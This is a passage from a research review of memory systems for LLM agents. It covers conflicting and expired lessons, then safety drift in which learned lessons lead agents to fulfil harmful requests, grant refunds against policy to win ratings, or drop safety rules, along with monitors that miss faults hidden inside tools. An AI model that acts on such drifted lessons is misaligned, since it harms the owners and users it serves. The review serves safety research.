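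The study didn't test an agent that could search the past runs without any lessons, and such an agent might have done as well. Chen and colleagues tested complete past runs by placing them all in the prompt. On the 133 hard coding tasks, this raised success from 35.3% to at most 39.6%, while the best memory system reached 42.6%. Over a larger group of tasks, the agent with complete runs took about 34% fewer steps than without memory, apparently because it could reuse details that summaries leave out. But on the hard tasks it read 16 to 33 million input tokens per task, compared with 6.5 million without memory. Chen and colleagues recommend recording how earlier solutions came about and when they apply, which is close to WikiTrace's design.

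### Costs and limits

Using WikiTrace costs 1.17 times as much per task as using the same lessons without links. Building its memory takes one model call per run. To check whether the older systems did worse only because too little computation went into building their memories, Lee and colleagues ran AWM's distiller over the training runs nine times, and the ExpeL and ReasoningBank distillers three times each. WikiTrace still had the highest average.

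The design will not scale as it stands, because every lesson goes into every prompt. In the printed ALFWorld example, 50 training runs produced 141 lessons. At that rate, 1,000 runs would produce about 2,800, and the agent would need a way to retrieve only the relevant ones. A bad retrieval step could then return a wrong lesson and miss the one that contradicts it.

Checking a lesson against its source run also catches only the mistakes that the run contradicts. In the kitchen example from the previous section, the needless cabinet search ended in success, so an agent that checked the cabinet rule against that run might take the run as support for the rule.

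This problem would be worse in online memory, where the system keeps learning and a run made under a wrong rule could later serve as evidence for that rule. All of WikiTrace's source runs came from an agent without memory, so no earlier lesson could have influenced them. Its memory is read-only during tests, so when one agent discovers that a lesson is wrong, the next agent still receives it and has to discover the mistake again.

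## Conflicting lessons when conditions differ or change

When two lessons contradict each other, a WikiTrace agent can settle the contradiction by opening the runs behind them, if one of the runs shows that a lesson is wrong. But two sound runs can support opposite lessons if they come from different kinds of task, or if the environment changed between them.

### Three kinds of conflict

The right remedy depends on why the rules conflict:

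| Cause | Pair of rules | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One rule is false | "Hold the object when you switch on the lamp." / "Leave the object beside the lamp." | Delete the false rule. |
| The rules hold under different conditions | "Put every requirement into the search query." / "Keep the search query short." | Add to each rule the condition under which it applies. |
| One rule was true and has expired | "Place the order from the cart page." / "Choose a delivery date before you place the order." | Date the old rule and suspend it. |

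A remedy that suits one cause of conflict can do harm when the cause is different. If a system deletes one of the search rules, the agent gets worse at the searches that rule suited. If it adds a condition to the false lamp rule, the agent still fails whenever that condition holds. Deleting the old checkout rule works, but the agent will need that rule again if the shop brings the old page back.

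Many systems treat all contradictions alike. ExpeL's distiller votes down one of the conflicting rules, as if it were false. In *FadeMem* (2026), newer memories suppress older ones, as if every conflict meant the older one was out of date. An agent using that method would favour whichever rule it learned last, even if both were right under different conditions. Song and colleagues have a model write explicit conditions of use into the new entries. This suits such rules, but a model that tries to reconcile a true rule with a false one may invent a condition under which the false one holds.

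To tell the cases apart, a system needs a record of when each supporting run took place and what kind of task it involved. If both rules come from runs in the same period on the same kind of task, one of them is probably false. If older runs support one rule and recent runs support the other, the older rule has probably expired. But if an agent shops for common products first and rare ones later, the older rule may look expired even though it still holds for common products.

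Agents also can't use dates to resolve a conflict when conditions change back and forth. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests agents on 541 conflicts in memories about users. In 121 of them, the user alternates between behaviours, for example by dropping a habit and then trying it again, so the most recent memory may not describe the user's current behaviour.

### What expired lessons cost

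*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) altered the checkout in WebShop so that clicking "Buy Now" leads to an advertisement page where only one button completes the purchase, and the correct button changes twice. Agents with four kinds of memory succeeded in 80% to 85% of 20 rounds before the first change and in 0% to 20% after each change. An agent without memory succeeded in 15% before the first change, 5% after it and 0% after the second, so the main effect of the outdated records was that memory no longer helped.

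GLOVE compares the result of each action with stored results of the same action in the same situation. If the results repeatedly differ, it tries the action again and replaces the old records. With this check, the four agents scored 85% to 95% after each change.

One repeat is enough if an action always has the same result. Random results take far more. For K possible outcomes, Yin and Du prove that the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε in total, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

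α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

repeats. With two outcomes, 220 repeats guarantee that each probability is within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. An agent can't repeat a real purchase even once for the sake of a test, so GLOVE also has a slower mode, which hides the doubtful record and waits for evidence from ordinary tasks.

Changes that reverse are especially hard to notice. In a grid game, one move led into a hole after the first change and became safe again after the second. An agent whose memory kept only the latest result of each move never tried that move again in 381 actions, and it solved none of the 20 rounds after the second change. With GLOVE, which rechecks suspect records even if the agent avoids the action, it solved 15.

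Workflows also lose value when a website changes. In *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026), agents learned on one version of three web systems and then attempted the same tasks on another version or theme. AWM's success rate fell from 50.1% to 41.3%. The comparison did not include an agent without learned skills, so part of the fall may be because the changed pages were harder. Pop-ups that blocked the page lowered AWM's success rate to 16.9% on the changed sites, but also to 22.5% on the original ones, where the workflows were still current.

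*Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that skills written for one software release can become outdated without leaving any error log. A memory system also can't rely on the agent to notice that a lesson has expired. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had agents infer a hidden rule that later changed without warning. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 63.7% on identifying what had changed, and GPT-6 Sol scored 47.6%.

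### Retiring rules without deleting them

*Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by researchers at Amazon Web Services, calls the underlying problem the retention-forgetting dilemma. An agent that keeps every rule receives outdated and contradictory advice, but one that discards rules when they fail has to relearn them if the old conditions return.

They set four requirements for a system that learns in a changing environment, and assign them to three roles, all played by a language model:

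| Requirement | How the system meets it |
|---|---|
| Judge rules by real outcomes | Once the outcome is known, a critic compares the agent's reasoning with the rules to its reasoning without them on the same case. |
| Keep the evidence | A proposer adds each judgement to the rule's log, along with the conditions at the time. It may write new rules but never edits old ones. |
| Allow rules to be retired | A curator takes rules with consistently bad evidence out of the prompt, but keeps their text and logs. |
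| Govern rules in combination | The curator also writes "skills", which set priorities among rules, resolve conflicts and say when to abstain. |

The critic's comparison addresses a weakness of ACE's counters, which can credit a rule for a success that the agent would have had without it. The curator can also use the logged conditions to limit when a rule applies. For example, if a rule to buy after a sharp fall in price has failed only in a falling market, the curator can write a skill that applies the rule only in a rising market.

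Cui and colleagues give old and new evidence equal weight, which they acknowledge could slow adaptation. A formula from *From Memory to Skills* (2026) shows how slow an undated record can be. That system estimates a skill's reliability as

η = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

A skill that succeeds 20 times in a row has η = 21/22, or about 95%. If the environment then changes and the skill always fails, η takes another 20 trials to fall to 50%. Giving recent trials more weight would shorten the delay, but Cui and colleagues warn that it could also make the system forget lessons from rare conditions. In *From Memory to Skills*, the system narrows a skill's conditions if the skill fails outside its proper range, and archives the skill if it fails repeatedly.

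### Results on share prices

Cui and colleagues tested their method on five large US technology and internet stocks. The agent, Qwen3-VL-235B, used a chart of the past 20 days to predict the next five. The system learned from 2013–2016 data in batches of about 16 predictions, and the team tested the finished rules and skills on 2017 data. The table shows averages over five evaluation runs. The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to its variability, and drawdown is the largest fall from a peak.

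| Memory | Correct direction | Return per trade | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 0.16% | 0.53 | 34.5% |
| All rules kept | 46.3% | −0.08% | −0.12 | 35.2% |
| Rules scored and rewritten | 51.1% | 0.14% | 0.36 | 24.4% |
| Full system | 56.5% | 0.33% | 1.00 | 13.0% |

An agent that kept every rule performed worse than one with no memory, while an agent with the full system performed better. Cui and colleagues conclude that managing rules matters more than extracting them. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the four requirements, so the gain could come mainly from the critic's better diagnoses.

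A larger problem is that prices mostly rose from 2013 to 2017, as the study acknowledges, and it has no baseline that always predicts a rise. Three of the six final skills concern reversal, recovery or stabilisation after a decline. Such advice would do well in a rising market even if the system had learned nothing about when conditions change. The evidence behind the skills is also thin, because it stops at batch 7, after little more than 100 predictions.

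The experiment also does not test whether keeping retired rules helps when old conditions return. Cui and colleagues report no case in which the curator reactivated a rule. In the closest case, the logs of two retired rules helped the system write a replacement. This shows a different benefit of keeping evidence, since the new rule could avoid the faults of the old ones.

### RIZZ: a separate memory for each kind of task

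Where two rules hold under different conditions, a system can also keep them apart. RIZZ, developed at Oxford, divides its memory into branches. Each branch has its own successful examples, if-then rules and past mistakes. The system isn't told which kind of task is coming, so it has to choose a branch:

1. A model gives the task a two-part label, such as "complete-code-snippet/numpy-array". The first part names the function and the second the application.
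2. If the application closely matches an existing one in meaning (a vector similarity of at least 0.92), the system adopts the existing wording.
3. A branch with exactly the same label gets the task. Otherwise, the system looks at branches with the same function and divides the number of words their application labels share with the new one by the number of distinct words in both. It reuses the closest branch if the result is at least 0.40.
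4. If no branch qualifies and there is room for another, the system creates one.

A verifier scores each answer. Good answers can become examples, and the system distils batches of them into rules. The system also updates a helpful or harmful count for the rules it had retrieved. Later searches rank each rule by its similarity to the task multiplied by 1 + 0.3 × (helpful − harmful), with this factor kept between 0.3 and 3. The system also merges redundant branches and prunes old ones of little use.

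*RIZZ* describes separate playbooks for each branch, each family of branches and the whole domain. A rule should become more general only once there is evidence for it from several branches. This is stricter than counting supporting cases, because ten successes in one branch don't show that a rule works in another.

However, this hierarchy appears only in the paper's discussion of related work. The formulas include no family playbook or promotion threshold. Under them, the system can retrieve rules and successful examples from every branch, and only past mistakes are confined to the branch where they occurred. The system can therefore retrieve a rule for the wrong kind of task if the rule's wording is similar enough, even without any evidence from other branches.

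### RIZZ's results and the price of wrong routing

The main tests used Claude Haiku 4.5. TRACE presents eight varied task types in sequence, and StreamBench mixes medical diagnosis, programming and Wikipedia questions. LongMemEval-S contains questions about past conversations, and τ-Bench covers customer service. A-Mem is a memory system made of linked notes.

| Benchmark | No memory | A-Mem | ACE | RIZZ |
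|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 63.7 | 63.0 | 4.7 | 70.6 |
| StreamBench | 60.1 | 62.3 | 17.2 | 63.4 |
| LongMemEval-S | 20.2 | 32.2 | 8.2 | 48.4 |
| τ-Bench | 35.2 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

ACE's very low scores are weak evidence about whether one shared playbook causes conflicts. On TRACE and LongMemEval-S, its playbook outgrew the model's context window, and many tasks ended in an error. On the medical part of StreamBench, the scorer took the first number in each reply as the diagnosis. In a sample of replies, ACE had chosen the right diagnosis about 70% of the time but scored 9%.

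Putting everything into a single branch is a better test of whether the branches help. On 1,000 TRACE tasks with GPT-4o-mini, this lowered RIZZ's score from 50.5 to 48.5, while removing the verified memory lowered it to 43.9. Most of the benefit therefore came from having lessons, and a smaller part from separating them. Three runs with different random seeds on 720 tasks spanned 1.5 points, so the two-point loss from using a single branch is only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

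Several experiments show that poor routing can lower RIZZ's score by more than the branches raise it, though none measures how often RIZZ picks the wrong branch. The system scored 52.2 on the 720 tasks when GPT-4.1 chose the labels and 59.3 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Lowering the threshold for matching labels from 0.92 to 0.80, which merges labels more readily, reduced the score from 54.4 to 51.6, and raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the score just as much.

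Splitting tasks into too many branches can also leave too few examples in each. RIZZ split StreamBench's programming problems into about 40 branches, most with fewer than ten examples, and scored 46.7 on these problems, compared with 53.6 without memory. Merging the branches by programming library did not restore the score, so the problems may have had too little in common for lessons to help.

These benchmarks all vary the kind of task, but none changes an environment so that a correct rule stops being correct. RIZZ's results therefore apply to conflicts between conditions, but not to rules that become outdated.

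### One rule or all of them

When a website changes and one rule fails, other rules may also be out of date. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how far one failure should count against other entries. It tests stored facts instead of distilled rules, but the same question applies to both. For example, when a user changes phone number, only the number is out of date, but when the user moves to another city, the commute, gym and doctor may all have changed.

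RegimeCouncil chooses between two policies for judging stored facts. The local policy judges each fact by its own latest result, and the global policy pools recent results for all facts. To see whether a stored fact helped, RegimeCouncil compares each answer with one given without memory. It follows the local policy unless the global one would have done better over the last eight results. It beat the better of the two fixed policies in all 30 main settings, by a median of 7.3 points on cases where the two policies disagreed.

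The advantage was larger when groups of facts expired together. RegimeCouncil then got 94.2% of the disputed cases right, compared with 66.3% for a policy that consulted other facts only when a fact had no clear result of its own. But a simpler method that followed whichever policy had recently done better also reached 94.2%. The results therefore support switching between the two policies more than they support RegimeCouncil's way of switching. Late feedback also weakened RegimeCouncil, whose standard version fell behind the better fixed policy on the smallest store, of 16 facts, when results arrived eight or more tasks late.

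### A checkout page that changes and changes back

This invented example compares Cui and colleagues' system with RIZZ. An agent makes 30 purchases from a shop. On the old checkout page, it can place the order straight from the cart (rule A). On the new page, it must first choose a delivery date (rule B). The shop then restores the old page, which has no date field. Cui and colleagues' system reviews its rules after every five purchases.

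| Purchases | Cui and colleagues' system | RIZZ |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10, old page | The system learns A and logs its successes. | The system learns A, which collects eight helpful marks. |
| 11–20, new page | A fails in purchases 11–15. The curator retires A and the proposer adds B, which works in 16–20. | A fails three times before the agent finds the date field. The system adds B and keeps A. |
| 21–30, old page | B fails in purchases 21–25. The curator can then restore A, with its log. | A is still available, so the agent can use it at once if it ignores B. |

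Cui and colleagues' system gives clearer advice while the new page is in use, but it can lose up to five purchases after each change. If the curator had noticed that A failed only on pages with a date field, it could have kept both rules in a skill that uses B when the page has that field and A otherwise. The system would then have lost no purchases after the second change. More generally, an agent can keep an expired rule as a conditional one if it can see which conditions apply.

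RIZZ would probably put all 30 purchases in one branch, because the request to buy something doesn't mention the page's design. Even a label that did mention it might not separate them, because "shop-checkout" and "shop-checkout-delivery-date" share two of four distinct words, a similarity of 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.40. The helpful and harmful counts don't separate the rules quickly either. After eight helpful and three harmful marks, A's factor is 2.5, while B starts at 1. If the agent receives both rules and succeeds by following B, the system may credit both.

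Neither system would detect the return of the old page if B kept working there. If the restored page had an optional date field, for example, every purchase would succeed with an unnecessary step, and nothing would prompt the agent to try A again, much as the agent in the grid game never retried the safe move. Occasionally testing retired rules would reveal the change. Here the agent could test A safely by checking whether the order button is active before choosing a date.

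## Lessons that raise the score and weaken safety

A lesson can be accurate and fit the task, and the agent's owner might still reject it. Distillers record behaviour that accompanied success in past runs. If the measure of success omits a constraint, such as a refund policy or a customer's privacy, the runs contain no sign that it matters, so the lesson can omit it too.

In this invented example, a shop allows refunds only for faulty goods but judges its customer-service agent by customers' ratings:

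| Complaint | What the agent does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The shoes arrived damaged | gives a refund | 5 |
| The customer no longer likes the shoes | explains the policy | 2 |
| Another customer no longer likes the shoes | gives a refund | 5 |

The obvious lesson is "Offer unhappy customers a refund early", which fits all three runs. WikiTrace allows a lesson to be checked against its source runs, but here the check would only confirm it, because the refunds did earn high ratings and the record doesn't include the shop's losses.

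The same signal also favors dropping lessons that state a constraint. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a memory selected purely for task performance gradually loses its safety-critical entries. A rule like "Ask the user before deleting files" adds a step and rarely turns a failure into a success, so a system that prunes by usefulness may drop it. Lee and colleagues' Regression measure would not reveal the loss, because it counts tasks the agent can no longer solve and leaves out harmful requests it has stopped refusing.

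This section covers accidental drift, in which the agent learns from ordinary work and no attacker is needed. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the separate problem of deliberate tampering, using sequences of 21 tasks, nine of them malicious.

### The misevolution experiments

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call such drift misevolution. One of their experiments used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past runs, with Qwen3-Coder-480B as the backbone. The agent spent three rounds on real software issues from SWE-Bench-Verified. It then received 160 requests for malicious code, with its strategies in the prompt:

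| Condition | Requests refused | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Distilled strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Distilled strategies with a warning | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The warning told the agent to treat its memories as references and make an independent decision. It recovered only part of the loss.

The second experiment used past actions with their feedback instead of distilled lessons. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history and a new request. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the owner in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with 0% without memory. In one medical case, Gemini offered a user with a gunshot wound only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. The warning lowered the average to 51.4%.

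Because the researchers wrote these histories, the result shows that agents will follow such a memory, but not how often ordinary work produces one. A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service addresses that question more directly. The agent, driven by Qwen2.5-72B, behaved steadily until its safety collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. The agent developed this habit without anyone writing it into the memory, but each check used only ten test queries, so the simulation is weak evidence that such collapses are typical.

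### A retest with newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar 40-case test with 11 newer models. These are the average shares of unsafe responses:

| Domain | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

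The sales figures are the least convincing, since the models gave unsafe responses almost half the time without any memory. In the other three domains, the unsafe responses were due to memory. The effect also depended heavily on the model. In customer service, GPT-5.2 went from no unsafe responses without memory to 100% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in any domain. The reminder eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but changed nothing in customer service, and two other models did worse in sales with it. With about ten cases per domain, small changes may be due to chance.

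The same report includes a contrary result. Agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and could rewrite their own instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid commands in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often with all four models. The success rate fell from 53% to 33% with Qwen3-32B, but with two of the others only one fewer attack succeeded.

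However, 34 of the forum's 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness. These agents had learned from material that included the constraint, so the result fits the mechanism behind the refund lesson. The result also concerns resistance to attackers rather than willingness to carry out a harmful request.

### Memories built only from harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience is enough to cause the problem. Lee and colleagues cite this study among their reasons for measuring the failures that memory introduces. The team, which overlaps with the one that had damaged parts of ExpeL's memory, built AWM workflows from 812 WebArena tasks and from 269 harmless household tasks. It then gave seven models harmful requests. The table shows the average share that the agents carried out:

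| Harmful requests | No memory | With AWM |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserART, 100 browser tasks | 47.1% | 59.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench, 657 web tasks | 48.8% | 52.2% |
| SafeAgentBench, 269 household tasks | 22.5% | 30.2% |

The share rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model on BrowserART, went from 17% to 23%.

With ReasoningBank, five models carried out 53.4% of the harmful requests in BrowserART, compared with 41.2% without memory. With extra instructions of the same length in place of the memory items, they carried out 42.6%, so the longer prompt does not explain the rise.

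Annotators also examined cases in which memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the memory supplied either a general routine for getting things done or an action that is dangerous in some settings, such as lighting something. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, it mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which allowed a plan that would have failed to work. Part of the rise in unsafe responses therefore reflects agents becoming more competent, not less likely to refuse.

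Adding records of refusals to the memory limited the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Like "refund", "refuse" is an incomplete lesson unless the agent also learns when to do it.

### Correct procedures can do harm too

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the two Zhang teams in earlier sections) found the same pattern with five other models. Skills distilled from successful harmless runs raised accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the share of harmful requests on which an agent took at least one prohibited action, whether or not it finished the task, from 43.1% to 53.4%.

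Skills written by experts raised the unsafe rate by 12.7 points, so the problem isn't limited to constraints lost in distillation. A correct procedure for uploading files helps with any upload, including one that the agent should refuse. Skills picked at random from the same collection left the rate at 43.4%, about the same as without skills, which suggests that skills raise the rate only when they suit the request.

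Distillation does seem to make the effect stronger. With Qwen3-30B, the researchers compared skills with the runs they came from:

| What the agent receives | Household tasks | Online tools | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Source runs | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% |
| Distilled skills | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |
| Distilled skills without their steps | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |

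The distilled skills raised the unsafe rate on all three benchmarks, while the source runs barely changed it on two of them. Removing the steps undid most or all of the increase. Skills and runs differ in length, wording and structure, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. It also covers only one model.

Zhang and colleagues also let a model revise the skills for 100 steps and selected the revisions by their success on harmless tasks. Accuracy on these tasks rose by another 9.6 points on average, but the unsafe rate also rose by another 4.9 points, even though the process never included a harmful request.

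### Reading, editing and deleting lessons

One reply to these findings is that written lessons are easier to control than a model's weights, which nobody can inspect by reading. A shop manager who reads "Offer unhappy customers a refund early" can see that the lesson conflicts with the refund policy and correct or delete it.

Deleting the whole memory also restores the original agent, because its weights never changed. Deleting a single lesson is less reliable, since a distiller can write it again from the stored runs. Changes made by retraining are harder to undo. When Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a model that had trained itself, its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. They recommend logging every change to an agent and keeping a safe version to restore.

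Reading an agent's updates to check for faults works best when the fault is visible in the text. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) let a personal assistant revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools during ordinary tasks. Some updates turned a solution for one task into an "always" rule, and others dropped the context in which a piece of information applied. One tool the assistant wrote hid sensitive details only on request. A careful reviewer could notice any of these faults.

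SEABench's main result overstates how common such faults are. The agent that revised itself had 43.9% unsafe outcomes and the agent that couldn't had none, but Das and colleagues had searched for tasks on which only the revised agent failed. Over all the candidate tasks, the rates were 32% for the revised agent and 24% for the other, and even those candidates came from the search.

Automated review can also help. In Mao and colleagues' system, one model reads each new skill and a second deletes or narrows unsafe passages. Together with checks when the agent retrieves a skill, this reduced harm on later harmless tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%. But those skills came from malicious tasks and often contained explicitly harmful steps, which lessons from ordinary work may not contain.

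Zhao and colleagues print a case that a reviewer would almost certainly miss. The agent had retrieved three memory items, which in essence advised it to:

- identify and activate key components, such as lights
- find objects, pick them up and put them where they belong
- break the task into smaller steps

The request was to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. The agent explained how each of the three memory items applied, then planned to carry out the request. None of the items is false or unsafe by itself, and they would suit many household tasks. The danger comes from combining them with this request, which someone reviewing the memory never sees.

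Approving lessons one at a time also misses their combined effect. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, agents that retrieved more items behaved less safely, even though each item was harmless by itself. Reviewers also can't tell from a lesson's text how a particular model will respond to it, as the customer-service results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show. A missing condition is harder to notice than a wrong statement, particularly after repeated rewriting has removed it. *When Not to Imitate* (2026) describes a memory that records where each skill stops applying. This memory improved task performance and reduced the success of attacks by 4.6%.

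Reviewers therefore need to test what the agent does with its lessons. Shao and colleagues advise running safety tests before each change takes effect. For the refund agent, these would include unreasonable requests from customers who will give a low rating if refused. Such tests can catch a harmful rule that looks harmless, but only in the situations they cover.

A check during the task can take the request into account. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and blocks responses that look harmful. The monitor caught 89% of the harmful responses when the agent had revised its memory procedures, but only 55% when the agent had revised its tools, because a fault inside a tool may never appear in the reasoning.

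Zhang and colleagues instead had a checker examine each proposed action, along with the request and the steps so far, before the agent could carry it out. With Qwen3-30B and distilled skills, the checker lowered the unsafe rate from 30.7% to 6.9% with online tools and from 66.2% to 20.0% in computer use. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell by 3 to 8 points but stayed higher than without skills. On household tasks, the agent took a prohibited action on 44% of harmful requests even with the checker.
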